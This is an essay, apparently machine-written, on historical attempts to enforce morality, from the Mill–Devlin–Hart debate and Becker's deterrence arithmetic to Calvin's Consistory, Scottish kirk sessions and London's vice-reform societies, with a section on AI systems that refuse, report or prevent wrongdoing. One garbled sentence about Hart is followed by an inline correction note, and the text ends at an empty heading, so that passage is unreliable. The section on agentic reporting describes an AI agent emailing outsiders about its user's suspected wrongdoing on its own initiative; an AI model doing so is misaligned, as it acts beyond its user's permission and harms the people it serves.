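# What historical attempts to enforce morality imply for AI systems that police human conduct

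## What counts as enforcing morality and how its effects are measured

Enforcing morality means using sanctions to make people act as a moral rule requires. Governments do it through the criminal law, churches have done it through their own courts, and neighbours and employers do it without any law. In *Enforcing Morality*, the philosopher Steven Wall counts more than punishment as enforcement, including penalties that only make an act less attractive and the withdrawal of benefits, as when a state stops funding art it finds offensive. By this broad definition, every legal system enforces some morality, since laws against murder and burglary do, and hardly anyone objects to those. People disagree about enforcement against conduct such as drunkenness, gambling or sex outside marriage, where the participants are willing and may harm no one else.

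A morals offence is conduct that an authority punishes because it holds the conduct to be wrong, whether or not anyone involved complains of harm. Most of the practical trouble with enforcement arises when nobody complains. If a thief takes a bicycle, the owner wants it back and tells the police where and when it vanished. The owner is a complainant, meaning a person harmed by an act who has a reason to report it. If a man in a town that forbids alcohol drinks whisky at home with a friend, there is no complainant, because the friend and the seller both took part willingly. The authorities will learn of the drinking only if they go looking or somebody informs on the drinkers.

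The Stanford law professor John Kaplan (1977), in *Non-Victim Crime and the Regulation of Prostitution*, preferred to call such offences "consensual" rather than "victimless", because the participants and their families may well suffer. No one sees himself as a victim at the time, so the police must start cases themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Victimless Crime* notes that the participants also have a reason to keep quiet, because a complaint would expose them to prosecution.

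When nobody complains, enforcers rely on informers, private persons who report others' offences for pay, duty or spite. They also search homes, tap telephones and send out decoys, officers who pose as customers or willing partners. Kaplan traced much of the American case law on illegal searches to offences of this kind, and described officers peeping into toilets to catch homosexual men. No police force can pursue every offence it might uncover, so the police use discretion and tend to pursue what people can see. Mijares and Klinger note in *Police*, an encyclopedia entry on crimes without complainants, that residents often telephone the police about prostitution in their street, while the same trade in an expensive hotel room rarely comes to official notice. The result is often selective enforcement, which means applying a general rule mainly to some groups or persons.

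### Whether immorality alone justifies punishment

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the best-known case against punishing private vice. Mill's harm principle allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". This rules out paternalism, which coerces people to keep them from harming themselves, as motorcycle helmet laws do. It also rules out legal moralism, which coerces people because what they do is wrong. Mill meant the principle to restrain public opinion as well as the law. He never defined harm, and critics have objected to this ever since.

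A British government committee came close to Mill's position a century later. An Act of 1885 had made homosexual acts between men illegal, and by 1954 more than a thousand men a year were going to prison for them, according to UK Parliament's *Wolfenden Report*. The committee, chaired by John Wolfenden, reported in September 1957 that some private morality and immorality must remain "not the law's business". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought the committee's principles strikingly similar to Mill's, records that it voted twelve to one to legalise homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. It also advised keeping prostitution legal but driving solicitation off the streets, where it was a nuisance to others. Parliament legislated on street soliciting in 1959. It did not change the law on homosexuality until the Sexual Offences Act 1967, according to the Human Dignity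 Trust's *Wolfenden Report*.

Patrick Devlin, then a judge, attacked the committee's reasoning in a lecture to the British Academy, *The Enforcement of Morals* (Devlin, 1959). He pointed out that under the criminal law of the time, a victim's consent was no defence to murder or to most assaults. He argued that if the law existed only to protect individuals, a person could waive that protection. Since he cannot, the law seems to protect a principle, the sanctity of life. It also seemed to Devlin that the committee itself was willing to punish immorality under another name. It wanted to keep punishing men who live off a prostitute's earnings, which it called exploitation, while conceding that the arrangement is mostly voluntary and suits both sides.

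Devlin argued that a society is a community of ideas about how its members should live as well as how they should be governed, and that it will fall apart without some agreement on good and evil. In his view, a society needs a common morality as much as it needs a government, so it may defend that morality just as it defends its government against treason and sedition, including sedition in private. One man who gets drunk at home every night seems to harm nobody else, but Devlin asked, "suppose a quarter or a half of the population got drunk every night"? Nobody can say in advance how many people would have to do so before society had an interest in stopping them, so he concluded that no area of private conduct is beyond the law's reach in principle.

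Devlin wanted the law to enforce morality only within limits. In the same lecture he argued that lawmakers should allow the greatest individual freedom consistent with the integrity of society, respect privacy, and be slow to make new moral laws, since indignation may fade within a generation. The law had to rest on a judgement that any twelve jurors might agree on after discussion, not just on a majority's dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* reads Devlin as holding that immorality gives the state a reason to punish, which privacy, liberty or bad consequences can override. He thought they overrode it for adultery and, in the end, for private homosexual acts.

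This is the most defensible form of moralism, and it does not depend on predicting that society will collapse. It also raises a hard question for Mill's side. Joel Feinberg, who wrote the fullest modern defence of the harm principle, counts a setback as a harm only if it wrongs someone. The loser of a tennis match has not been harmed in the sense relevant to law, because nobody wronged him. If wrongness helps determine which setbacks the law may address, the moralist may ask why it gives the law no reason to act against conduct that harms nobody.

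Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) by first distinguishing positive morality, which a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the general principles by which anyone may judge what the group accepts. Some societies have condemned and punished association between white and black people. Their positive morality supported this, but that does not settle whether they were justified. Hart also argued that coercion needs justifying because it hurts the people it punishes and restricts those who obey out of fear. He thought this restriction especially cruel in sexual matters, because sexual impulses are a recurrent part of daily life, while for most people the impulse to steal is not.

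Hart granted that no society can last without rules on violence, honesty and property, but the harm principle already covers those. Devlin's claim about collapse needed a much stronger premise, that a society is identical with its whole morality at a given moment, so that any change in the morality destroys the society. On that view, if English attitudes to sex changed, one would have to say that one England had vanished and another had replaced it. Devlin also offered no evidence that lax morals had destroyed any society. Kaplan gave a small piece of evidence against the claim. Americans had begun to ignore the crime of fornication about 150 years before he wrote, and warnings of national decline had proved premature.

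Hart's reply seems to me-free readers and partisans alike to have sunk the claim about collapse.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted; the text continues here.]

Hart's argument refutes the claim about collapse but not the more modest moralism, which may explain why opinion about who won the debate has shifted. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, recalls that criminal-law theorists of the mid-1960s saw an unambiguous victory for Hart, whereas well over half the contributors to a journal's 2013 anniversary issue thought Devlin had the better of the debate. The two camps differ less in practice than in principle, because anyone who thinks that wrongness is a reason to punish must still ask whether punishment works and what drawbacks it has. Devlin himself thought that adultery stayed outside the criminal law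 only because a law against it would be too difficult to enforce.

### Compliance and its costs

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever one believes, and conviction means believing that the rule is right. Devlin quoted a court of African elders who, in a family dispute of 1942, could order a man to divide his crops but had "not power to make you behave like an upright man". Compliance that rests on fear alone is likely to end when enforcement stops. It may also be less complete than it looks because of displacement, in which the forbidden conduct moves to another place, product, supplier or time instead of stopping.

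Enforcement can also provoke backlash, meaning that it increases the forbidden conduct or opposition to the rule or its makers. Kaplan thought that prosecuting young marijuana users made them hostile to the police and interfered with drug education. Corruption occurs when enforcers sell or abuse their powers. Kaplan judged that illegal gambling was probably the main source of corruption in American police forces, because a gambling business needs police protection to flourish.

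A black market is the illegal supply of a forbidden good or service to people who still want it. A ban drives out law-abiding suppliers and raises the price, and the profit goes to those willing to break the law, an effect legal scholars call a "crime tariff". Quality may also fall. Devlin, who assumed that abortion was wrong, observed that it was dangerous largely because its illegality left it to unskilled people. But a black market does not prove that a ban has failed. Kaplan believed that high prices had probably kept heroin addiction down, though they also made it almost impossible for addicts to pay for the drug by honest work.

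### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. In the simplest version,

expected penalty = p × f

where p is the chance of detection and f is the punishment, expressed in money. Suppose that a town fines drinkers £500 and catches one drinking session in a hundred. The expected penalty is £5, and a person who cares only about averages will drink whenever the evening is worth more than that to him. To raise the figure to £50, the town can catch ten sessions in a hundred or set the fine at £5,000. The larger fine looks cheaper, since it needs no more police.

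The evidence doesn't support that shortcut. Tyler (2024), summarising the research on deterrence, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Morals offences lack a complainant, which makes punishment less likely. An offender must be caught, prosecuted and convicted, so if the police catch 5 per cent of offenders, prosecute half of those and win two cases in five, only 1 per cent are punished. Harsher penalties can lower that share further, because, as Devlin noticed, juries who think a law too strict take a merciful view of the facts. If a fine is raised tenfold and courts then let off nine in ten of the people they would once have fined, the expected fine for an offender stays the same.

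Becker's full model asks what enforcement costs everyone. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* gives the total as

D(O) + C(O, p) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D the damage they do, C the cost of catching offenders, and b the share of the penalty that is a loss to society. For fines, b is close to zero because the money only changes hands, but this is not true of prison. In these terms, Mill and Devlin disagree about the size of D. A follower of Mill puts the damage done by private drinking near zero, which makes almost any spending on catching drinkers a waste. A moralist puts the damage higher but still has to count the cost of catching them.

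### Why the effects are hard to measure

The most important number, the number of offences (O), can't be observed directly. Officials usually have a count of arrests, which is roughly the number of offences multiplied by the chance of catching each. Suppose that people commit 100,000 forbidden acts in a year and the police catch 1 per cent, making 1,000 arrests. The next year the police double their efforts and catch 2 per cent, and the number of acts falls to 80,000. Arrests rise to 1,600. Offences have fallen by 20 per cent, but anyone judging by arrests would think they had risen by 60 per cent. If the police had stopped enforcing the law instead, arrests would have fallen to zero, and the policy would have looked like a success.

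Victims' reports provide a measure of theft that does not depend on police initiative, but such a measure seldom exists for morals offences. The rise in imprisonment that prompted the Wolfenden inquiry therefore cannot, by itself, show whether homosexual acts had become more common or the police more active. Kaplan cited about 500,000 marijuana arrests in the United States in a single year, enough to overburden the courts, yet judged that the police caught too small a share of users to frighten the rest. He relied partly on the reasons abstainers gave for not using marijuana, and few of them ranked the law high. Such answers are useful but limited evidence, since people do not always know why they refrain.

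Researchers use proxies, which are measurable things that should rise and fall with the hidden conduct, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver for drinking. A proxy misleads when something else changes it or when it responds years late. Surveys are biased too, because people who hide an act from the police may also hide it from an interviewer. They may hide it more as enforcement tightens, which makes the enforcement look more effective than it is. Displacement distorts local figures. Mijares and Klinger report that after undercover operations, prostitutes lie low or change location until the pressure eases, so a street can empty while the trade continues elsewhere. Corruption is even harder to detect, because an officer who takes a bribe makes no arrest, and his district looks obedient in the records. The most persuasive findings come from several measures that have different weaknesses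 but agree, or from a comparison with a similar place where enforcement did not change.

### Refusing, reporting and preventing

The ways an AI system can respond to human wrongdoing affect this calculation differently. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to forge a prescription. If the chatbot refuses, he has to find another system, ask a friend, or do the work himself. Refusal makes the offence take more effort but doesn't make him more likely to be caught, and its effect depends on how easily he can go elsewhere.

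The system may instead report him to the company that runs it, the pharmacy or the police. Agentic reporting is when an AI agent, a system that can act through tools such as email, tells someone other than its user about suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative. It raises p and provides a witness to private conduct with no stake in keeping quiet, which morals offences have always lacked. People must still decide whether the report is true and what to do about it.

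A prevention system is a machine that makes a class of wrongful acts impossible instead of punishing them afterwards. For example, if a pharmacy's computer releases a drug only when it receives a code from the doctor's own system, a forged paper prescription is useless, however convincing it looks. The chance of detection and the size of the penalty stop mattering, and compliance no longer depends on fear or conviction. But the computer also blocks a patient who needs the drug when his doctor's system has failed, and he cannot break the rule first and explain himself to a court later.

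## Church courts in Geneva and Scotland

Geneva was a city of about 12,000 people when it broke with its Catholic bishop and, in 1536, voted to become Protestant. Five years later its magistrates asked the French theologian John Calvin, whom they had earlier expelled, to come back and lead the church. Calvin would return only if the city taught everyone a catechism and had a system of discipline to make residents behave as Christians. He designed the Consistory to provide that discipline. It first met in December 1541, and Calvinist churches across Europe took it as their model. The Scottish version was the kirk session, a court in each parish. John Knox, the leading Scottish reformer, lived in Geneva from 1556 to 1559 and thought it "the most perfect school of Christ" since the apostles. The church courts of Geneva and Scotland have among the strongest claims of any authority to have made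 a whole population keep strict moral rules.

### From summons to penance

Geneva's Consistory was made up of five or six pastors and twelve lay elders, all of them members of the city's councils. A syndic, one of Geneva's four chief magistrates, presided. Watt (2020) reports in *The Consistory and Social Discipline in Calvin's Geneva* that only about half the elders came to a typical Thursday meeting, so pastors made up roughly half of those present. The accused had to answer in person, without a lawyer, and anyone who ignored a summons risked jail.

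Pastors and elders reported what they had seen themselves. From 1550 the pastors also visited households before communion to ask about beliefs and quarrels. But there were too few of them to watch the whole city, and Watt concludes that they depended on residents to report one another. The minutes seldom name the residents who did so. Shared belief and private spite both seem to have motivated them, whereas later campaigns elsewhere had to pay informers.

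Some of the questions concerned faith. In minutes from late March 1542, translated in Christianity Today's *Getting Serious About Sin*, Jaques Emyn had to explain his religion. He managed the Lord's Prayer and a few words of the creed, and the members told him to find a teacher. They asked a widow named Jaquemaz about attending sermons and about the child her son had had by her maid.

The mildest and most common outcome was an admonition, often from Calvin himself. The Consistory barred worse offenders from the Lord's Supper, the Calvinist communion service, which Geneva held only four times a year. By the later 1540s it could also order public penance, in which offenders knelt before the congregation and asked forgiveness of God and the state. It could not fine or jail anyone, so for those punishments it sent people to the Small Council, whose twenty-five members held most of the political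 and judicial power and could also whip, banish or execute.

Calvin and his colleagues meant these steps to bring the sinner back. *Discipline and Ignorance in Calvin's Geneva* (Manetsch, 2017) quotes Theodore Beza, Calvin's successor, who compared discipline to medicine that a pastor must fit to the patient. Repentance could therefore end an exclusion from communion whatever the offence. In August 1563 the Consistory excluded Louise Berthod, who had kicked a pregnant woman, killing her and her unborn child. It readmitted Berthod in December because she had confessed in public and the members believed she was sorry.

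The same principle was hard on anyone who denied the charge. Claude Mauris, a widow from the village of Jussy, came before the Consistory several times on suspicion of fornication and over a bitter quarrel with another woman, but admitted nothing. When she asked to return to communion in May 1560, the members refused and ordered the minister at Jussy to proclaim her excommunicate in front of the whole congregation. In August she asked again, saying she still did not understand why they were keeping her out. They told her to stay away until she was ready to confess, and the Council then banished her. On Christmas Day 1561 she came back briefly from exile in Savoy and admitted that she had done wrong and had almost come to blows with the other woman. The Consistory ordered her to confess before the parishioners of Jussy after the next Sunday's sermon, after which she could take communion, and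 recommended that the Council let her come home. Her confession does not show whether she had come to think herself guilty, because by then it was her only way back.

Kirk sessions had more power of their own. Elders and deacons easily outnumbered the ministers, and Watt notes that a session could impose secular penalties, even corporal punishment, without referring the offender to anyone. Sessions seem to have excluded people from communion less often than Geneva did. Adulterers, drunkards, slanderers and Sabbath breakers came before the sessions, according to ScotlandsPeople's *Registering illegitimate births*. The parents of a child born outside marriage might have to confess before the congregation, stay away from communion for a set period or pay a fine toward poor relief. Many churches had a raised stool of repentance, where offenders heard the minister's rebuke, sometimes on three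 Sundays.

### The scale of the work

In Calvin's time the Consistory summoned an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of Geneva's adults every year. If it had summoned 6 per cent at random each year, 46 per cent of adults would have been summoned at least once within a decade. The real share was smaller because some people were summoned repeatedly, but most Genevans must have known somebody who had been summoned.

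Manetsch counted 9,256 suspensions from communion between 1542 and 1609. Men received 64 per cent of them. The ten commonest grounds made up 78 per cent of the total:

| Offence | Suspensions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels and household disputes | 2,349 | 25.4% |
| Fornication and adultery | 1,174 | 12.7% |
| Scandals | 680 | 7.3% |
| Blasphemy | 518 | 5.6% |
| Lying and slander | 459 | 5.0% |
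| Catholic behaviour | 450 | 4.9% |
| Illicit dancing and singing | 445 | 4.8% |
| Rebellion | 431 | 4.7% |
| Drunkenness | 374 | 4.0% |
| Ignorance of the faith | 368 | 4.0% |

A quarrel usually has at least one complainant, whereas morals offences such as dancing often have none. The Consistory charged nothing, so even poor residents could bring grievances to it, and a good part of its work was therefore a service people wanted. In September 1559, two sisters-in-law from the village of Athenaz joined hands in front of its members because both hoped to take communion that Sunday. One had called the other a witch and been called a slut in return. Robert Kingdon, the historian who organised the publication of the Consistory's registers, wrote in 1972 of a "reign of moral terror", but he later thought the institution was more like compulsory counselling.

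The number of suspensions, like the number of arrests, depends on how zealous the enforcers are as well as on how people behave. Suspensions averaged less than one a meeting before 1555 and reached twelve a meeting in 1568, after Calvin's supporters had won control of Geneva.

### Whether people obeyed

Births are a better test, because a pregnancy is hard to hide from neighbours and the child may appear in a baptismal register. Historians use the illegitimacy ratio, the share of all births that take place outside marriage. They also look for prenuptial pregnancy, identified when a bride gives birth too soon after her wedding. A low illegitimacy ratio can coexist with a good deal of sex before marriage. In early modern England, for example, about a fifth of brides were pregnant, and marriage made their children legitimate.

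Geneva's authorities pursued both. They compared the dates of weddings and baptisms, and in 1557 the Council jailed Henri Fournier and his wife, Nicolarde Guex, for six days because their child was born six months after the wedding. Kingdon believed that the authorities had imposed one approved way of life on virtually everyone, at least in sex and marriage. Watt is more cautious. He accepts that illegitimacy stayed low, but points out that some unmarried women left the city to give birth. This displacement lowers the illegitimacy ratio without preventing any illicit sex. Watt also notes that illicit sex remained one of the most common reasons for a summons.

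A later Genevan count suggests how much such figures can miss. Chappuis (2014), in *Enquêter, baptiser, réprimer*, found 605 known illegitimate births between 1750 and 1770, or about 30 a year in a republic of some 25,000 people. That would be 4 per cent of births if the population had 30 births per thousand each year. Yet the courts prosecuted 45 to 50 couples a year over illegitimate pregnancies. Chappuis attributes the gap to miscarriages and to the many foreign women whom the magistrates banished after trial. Other women gave birth in secret.

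*Scottish illegitimacy ratios in the early modern period* (Leneman and Mitchison, 1987) applies the same measure to Scotland, where some of the evidence comes from kirk session minutes. If a parish's minutes record few illegitimate births, its parishioners may have had little sex outside marriage, or its elders may have been lax in pursuing cases.

The most serious reason to doubt that Geneva's church court changed people's behaviour is that the population itself changed. Most committed Catholics had left well before 1550, and Protestant refugees, most of them French, then roughly doubled the population. Suppose that a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 break some rule. If half of the offenders leave and 1,000 devout newcomers arrive who all keep the rule, the share of offenders drops from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. An edict of 1557 added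 to this effect by threatening a year's banishment for anyone who had been shut out of communion and did not seek to return.

Still, some Genevans did change. Watt cites research showing that within a decade most residents had learned enough of the new faith to be admitted to communion. There is evidence of conviction too. In 1548 the miller Jacques Pape, when asked why he had missed communion, said he was still in a quarrel with another man and had gone out of the city to play a board game. A widow told the Consistory she had stayed away for six or seven years because she could not forgive her brother's killer. Neither answer was what the members wanted to hear, which is a reason to believe them. Luca Pinelli, a Jesuit who despised the Calvinist faith, spent three days in Geneva in the 1590s and reported that he never heard anyone swear or blaspheme. His hostility makes the report more credible,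 although he could have learned little in three days on the streets about what went on indoors. Watt judges that the authorities had much less success against dancing, drunkenness and illicit sex than against blasphemy and Catholic worship.

Several things helped the Consistory succeed as far as it did. People lived close together, so offences were likely to be discovered, and the usual response was mild. Research on deterrence supports this combination over rare, savage punishment. Many residents also believed that taking communion in a state of hatred or unconfessed sin endangered their souls, and they wanted communion badly enough to queue for readmission before each service. An excluded Genevan had to submit or move away, whereas excluded Calvinists in France and the Netherlands could return to Catholicism.

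### Resistance and unequal treatment

Calvin's chief opponents, whom he called Libertines, were fellow Protestants who called themselves the Children of Geneva. They resented a moral regime run by French pastors. In February 1547 François Favre, a wealthy former councillor who had just served three days in jail for sleeping with two servants, refused to answer anyone on the Consistory except the syndic. Five days later he was elected to one of the city's councils. This backlash came from the established families whose support the system needed.

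Some critics fared worse. In the same year the authorities suspected Jacques Gruet, whom the Consistory had earlier summoned for dancing, of leaving an anonymous threat on a church pulpit. He confessed under torture, and they executed him. The wider struggle was over whether the Consistory or the Council had the final say on exclusion from communion, and as late as 1554 Calvin might have lost it. Then his supporters won the elections of 1555 and gave citizenship to dozens of French refugees. In May a drunken street fight, which lasted perhaps an hour and left one man slightly hurt, gave them a pretext to destroy the opposition. Four men were executed and about twenty fled to escape execution. The Consistory's busiest and most successful years came after this, so its record of reconciliation can't be credited to persuasion alone. Even then, ordinary citizens voting in the General Council rejected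 a harsher law on illicit sex in 1556.

Men made up almost 60 per cent of those the Consistory summoned for fornication or adultery between 1568 and 1582, so on the whole it did not go easier on them. But it told women to obey even violent husbands, and its members could overlook a servant's vulnerable position. In 1559 they pressed the Council to punish a thirteen-year-old for fornication after she told them that her master had raped her, and the Council jailed her. A law of 1566 set unequal penalties for men and women. A married man who slept with an unmarried woman faced twelve days in jail and three hours in the stocks, and if she was his servant, she faced banishment for life. A married woman who slept with an unmarried man was to be drowned. Punishment also depended on status, since magistrates readily banished foreigners for sexual offences but seldom banished citizens.

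Pregnancy exposed an unmarried woman's sexual offence, so she had a strong reason to conceal it. Some Scottish women hid pregnancies or killed newborn babies to avoid standing before the congregation. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Beam, 2020) describes a Genevan case of 1677. The Consistory summoned Louise Bouffa, a single woman whom a rich family had hired as a wet nurse, and asked where her own baby was. She said that it had been baptised in a nearby village and had died. When the village pastor denied the baptism, she admitted that she had given the child to a stranger. The Small Council fined the father, a respected lawyer in whose house she had worked, for the sex and for making her give the baby away. The Consistory barred her from communion. The officials punished the sin, but nobody went on to find out what had happened to the child, the one person who may have suffered serious harm.

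### Decline

The number of people appearing before the Consistory began to fall in the 1570s. Magistrates and pastors no longer agreed on how to promote morality, and Watt suspects that the severity of the 1550s had put off some lay leaders. He also suggests that Genevans may have learned to behave better. Some surely had, but the Consistory's loss of power explains more of the decline. By the early seventeenth century, influential men could avoid appearing before it, and it had lost its sole right to exclude people from communion.

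The later history of sexual offences also counts against the flattering explanation, because two centuries of discipline had not led people to follow the rule against sex outside marriage without enforcement. By the eighteenth century the Small Council had taken over cases that involved a pregnancy, and it opened about 5,000 of them between 1700 and 1792. These cases involved around one resident in 250 each year, which Chappuis takes as a sign of everyday behaviour rather than the debauchery of a few.

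Public penance lasted longer in Scotland, but it stopped applying equally to everyone. From the 1770s, kirk sessions increasingly rebuked offenders in private, especially men of high social standing. The poor were still almost always rebuked in front of the congregation until the 1820s.

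## Informers and the campaign against vice in London, 1690 to 1738

English church courts were losing their hold too. By the 1690s they could do little about a Londoner who swore in the street or drank through the Sunday sermon, and a group of reformers turned to the criminal law instead. Parliament had long since made swearing, drunkenness and Sunday trading punishable. But England had no professional police, and these morals offences seldom had a complainant, so nothing happened unless somebody took the trouble to tell a magistrate. Between 1690 and 1738 the Societies for the Reformation of Manners organised private citizens to do that. ("Manners" then meant moral conduct, not politeness.)

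The reformers had some reasonable arguments for enforcing the laws against vice. *The Movement for the Reformation of Manners, 1688-1715* (Craig, 1980) finds that the movement centred on the belief that God had saved England in 1688, when the Protestant William of Orange replaced the Catholic James II, and would abandon it to the French if it went on sinning openly. No evidence could test that belief, but the reformers also argued that apprentices robbed their masters to pay prostitutes and that husbands brought disease home to their families, which are harms even by Mill's standard. They also pointed out that magistrates were ignoring laws they had sworn to enforce. Queen Mary agreed, and in July 1691 she ordered the magistrates of Middlesex, the county around the City of London, to enforce them.

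### From blank warrant to fine

The gentlemen who ran the first society, several of them lawyers, removed nearly every inconvenience of informing. They printed blank warrants for the most common offences and employed about twenty people around London to fill them in and enter them in a register. An informer who heard a porter swear in a market went to one of these people, then took the completed warrant to a magistrate, who questioned him on oath and, if satisfied, signed it on the spot. The informer paid no clerk's fee and usually did not have to face the accused, who might first learn of the case when a constable came to collect the fine.

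The informer then returned the signed warrant to the person who had filled it in. An agent collected the week's warrants, and at a Friday meeting the society sorted them by parish and sent them to the constables. The society kept a summary of each warrant to check whether the constable had acted and whether the churchwardens had received the fine.

The system needed magistrates who would sign warrants. Ralph Hartley, a member of the first society, reportedly issued 800 in two months in the autumn of 1691. Parliament helped in 1695 with an Act that let magistrates punish swearing on the word of one witness instead of two. A common person paid a shilling for a first offence, and someone of higher rank paid two. A magistrate who neglected the Act risked a £5 fine, half of which went to the informer who proved the neglect.

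From 1694 the societies also published the names of people punished for prostitution and related offences, first in a Black Roll and then in yearly Black Lists. The societies meant the lists to shame offenders, and the lists also let donors see what their money had paid for.

### Who gained

The fines for drinking and trading on Sundays went to the parish poor. Under many laws, an informer could claim up to half of a fine, but the societies told their own informers not to profit. Many of these informers refused their share, and some drew a salary instead. *Reformation of Manners Campaigns*, from the digital archive London Lives, names Bodenham Rewse and James Jenkins as paid officers in 1693 and 1694. Both later became thief-takers, men who caught criminals for reward.

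The campaign asked the whole city to inform, as Iranians would be asked to do through a phone app three centuries later, but the work did not spread evenly among pious volunteers. Craig estimates that there were 150 to 200 informers at the peak. Dabhoiwala (2007), in *Sex and Societies for Moral Reform, 1688–1800*, found that a handful of specialists among them started most of the thousands of Sunday-trading cases in the surviving ledgers for 1704 to 1716.

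An unpaid informer gained nothing from a successful prosecution and might lose customers by it, but a dishonest one could make money by taking bribes not to prosecute. A woman who faced a whipping in Bridewell, a London house of correction, had a strong reason to pay, and the whipping yielded no fine to share. The satirist Edward Ward wrote that the reforming constable searched brothels "not to punish vice, but to get money". Ward was not a neutral witness, but in 1706 magistrates took action against constables in Cripplegate for extorting money from prostitutes and failing to account for fines. This kind of bribery depends on an enforcer who wants money, and an AI agent reporting its users would not want any.

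### The societies' own figures

Craig tabulated five Black Lists for years between 1699 and 1707, with each year running from December to December. They record between 911 and 1,259 punishments a year, most of them for "whoring". The societies then stopped printing names and issued totals for a wider range of offences.

| Year | Lewd or disorderly conduct | Brothels and disorderly houses | Gaming houses | Sunday trading | Swearing | Drunkenness | Total |
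|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1707–08 | 1,255 | 51 | 30 | 1,187 | 626 | 150 | 3,299 |
| 1708–09 | 794 | 32 | 10 | 1,523 | 575 | 42 | 2,976 |
| 1714–15 | 1,152 | 36 | 8 | 1,066 | 263 | 46 | 2,571 |
| 1715–16 | 1,066 | 9 | 8 | 621 | 102 | 14 | 1,820 |
| 1716–17 | 1,927 | 33 | 0 | 524 | 400 | 25 | 2,909 |
| 1717–18 | 1,253 | 31 | 8 | 429 | 205 | 17 | 1,943 |

By 1728 the total had fallen to 778.

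Historians use these figures cautiously. The later totals cover people "prosecuted and proceeded against", so an unknown number may have gone free, and Craig suspects that the societies changed the basis because bigger numbers looked better. Dabhoiwala compared the first Black Roll with court records and found many errors, duplications and omissions, though he thinks the Black Lists that followed were much more careful. He counts about 1,150 prosecutions of brothels, prostitutes and their clients across London in 1693, while the roll for that year has about 300 names, so the societies may have accounted for only about a quarter of the enforcement. They also claimed that Bridewell was punishing forty to fifty women a week through their efforts, about twice what their own lists support.

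### Rich and poor

Daniel Defoe complained in *The Poor Man's Plea* (1698) that the law punished the poor for vices the rich practised freely. In a verse satire of 1702, he observed of the yearly lists that "no Sir Harry or Sir Charles is here". Craig's reading of the lists supports his point, at least for women, since none of the names seems to belong to a mistress of the elite. Defoe was sympathetic to the societies he criticised, and when he joined the Edinburgh society in 1707, its members described him as already belonging to the English ones.

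The reformers answered that they could not reach what people did in private. John Disney, a clergyman and magistrate, argued that private vice was less provoking than vice that "revels in your streets". The distinction is reasonable, and the Wolfenden committee drew a similar one for prostitution. But it guarantees selective enforcement against the poor wherever they do in the street what others can afford to do indoors.

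Going after the powerful was dangerous. The Duke of Norfolk did pay a £5 fine in 1691 for gambling on a Sunday, but in March 1709 two constables who had arrested the Earl of Denbigh and Lord Craven at a gaming house had to confess publicly to "great impudence" and declare that the lords had done nothing unlawful. So the bias in the lists probably came as much from fear of retaliation as from the reformers' dislikes.

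### Magistrates and judges push back

In 1691 hostile Middlesex magistrates examined some 500 of Hartley's warrants. They reported that he had punished people for allowing drinking in houses that sold no drink, and had punished others who had been dead for two years. The reformers admitted two errors and called them trivial. In another case constables had taken a silver spoon from a distiller, Francis Askey, in place of a five-shilling fine for working on a Sunday. Nobody had heard his side, and the magistrates objected that he might have been doing an act of charity or necessity, which the law allowed.

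That was a good objection, but some of the people who made it had a personal interest in the matter. Hartley had fined one of the magistrates, Sir Thomas Rowe, for swearing three oaths, and Rowe had sent a colleague to offer Hartley "peace or war". Officials also worried that punishing alehouse keepers would reduce the beer duty that helped to pay for the war with France. Hartley lost his post in January 1692. By the end of that year, the Crown had made three of the society's leaders magistrates.

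The judges were harder to replace. In March 1709 a constable in Covent Garden arrested Ann Dickens, a known prostitute, on suspicion of being disorderly. Soldiers tried to stop him, and one of them killed John Dent, a reforming constable who had come to help make the arrest. At the trial for Dent's murder, Chief Justice Holt focused on the arrest. "What! Must not a woman of the town walk in the town streets?" he asked. He told the jury that Dickens had done no lewd act and that her unlawful arrest had provoked the soldiers. The reformers gave Dent a hero's funeral with more than a thousand mourners.

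Over the following years the courts turned Holt's view into a set of requirements. London Lives lists three: the accused must have a chance to answer, the charge must describe a specific act rather than a reputation, and a warrant must identify the person to be arrested. In October 1725 the Westminster magistrates applied the third and rejected general warrants, which had authorised constables to arrest anyone guilty of a range of offences. The societies' prosecutions dropped at once. Mass enforcement had depended on skipping the steps that protect innocent people, and was hard to sustain once those steps were required again.

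### The molly house raids of 1726

The campaign did its worst damage the following year. Sodomy carried the death penalty, and since the late 1690s informers had used spies and decoys against men who had sex with men. By the 1720s they were watching molly houses, the taverns and coffee houses where these men met. London Museum's *The curious case of Mr Hitchen* puts the number of houses under investigation at around twenty. A raid on Margaret Clap's house in Holborn led to forty arrests, and on 9 May 1726 the authorities hanged three of the men, including a milkman named Gabriel Laurence.

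Azfar (2012), in *Genealogy of an Execution*, traces the case to a quarrel. Mark Partridge, who frequented the houses himself, fell out with another man, let slip some of what he knew and went on to inform on a great many people. The societies' informers could hardly believe him at first, and four of them agreed only reluctantly to investigate. Partridge swore that he himself had had sex with Laurence. The admission could have hanged him, but he was a witness for the prosecution and went free.

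Several people, including Laurence's father-in-law, testified to his good character. Two dukes and an earl then told the king that the verdict rested on a single witness who was an accomplice, and obtained a reprieve. While the reprieve was still unsigned, Edmund Gibson, the Bishop of London and a leading supporter of the societies, got an official to look for more evidence. On 8 May two of the societies' constables swore that they too had seen Laurence commit the offence, and he died the next day.

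Azfar attributes the raids to recent failures. The societies had just lost their general warrants, and Gibson, who had failed to shut down London's masquerade balls, badly wanted a victory. Gibson's motive is inferred from his letters and the timing. Other historians have called the raids a pogrom and seen in them an efficient state hunting down a minority, but the later record counts against a settled policy of persecution. Between September 1727 and the end of 1750, London's main criminal court sentenced three men to death for sodomy, as many as died on that one morning. Neither explanation makes the evidence against Laurence any better. Under the law, Partridge could save his own life by accusing others, and a court that relied on his word could not undo a mistaken execution.

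### The end of the societies

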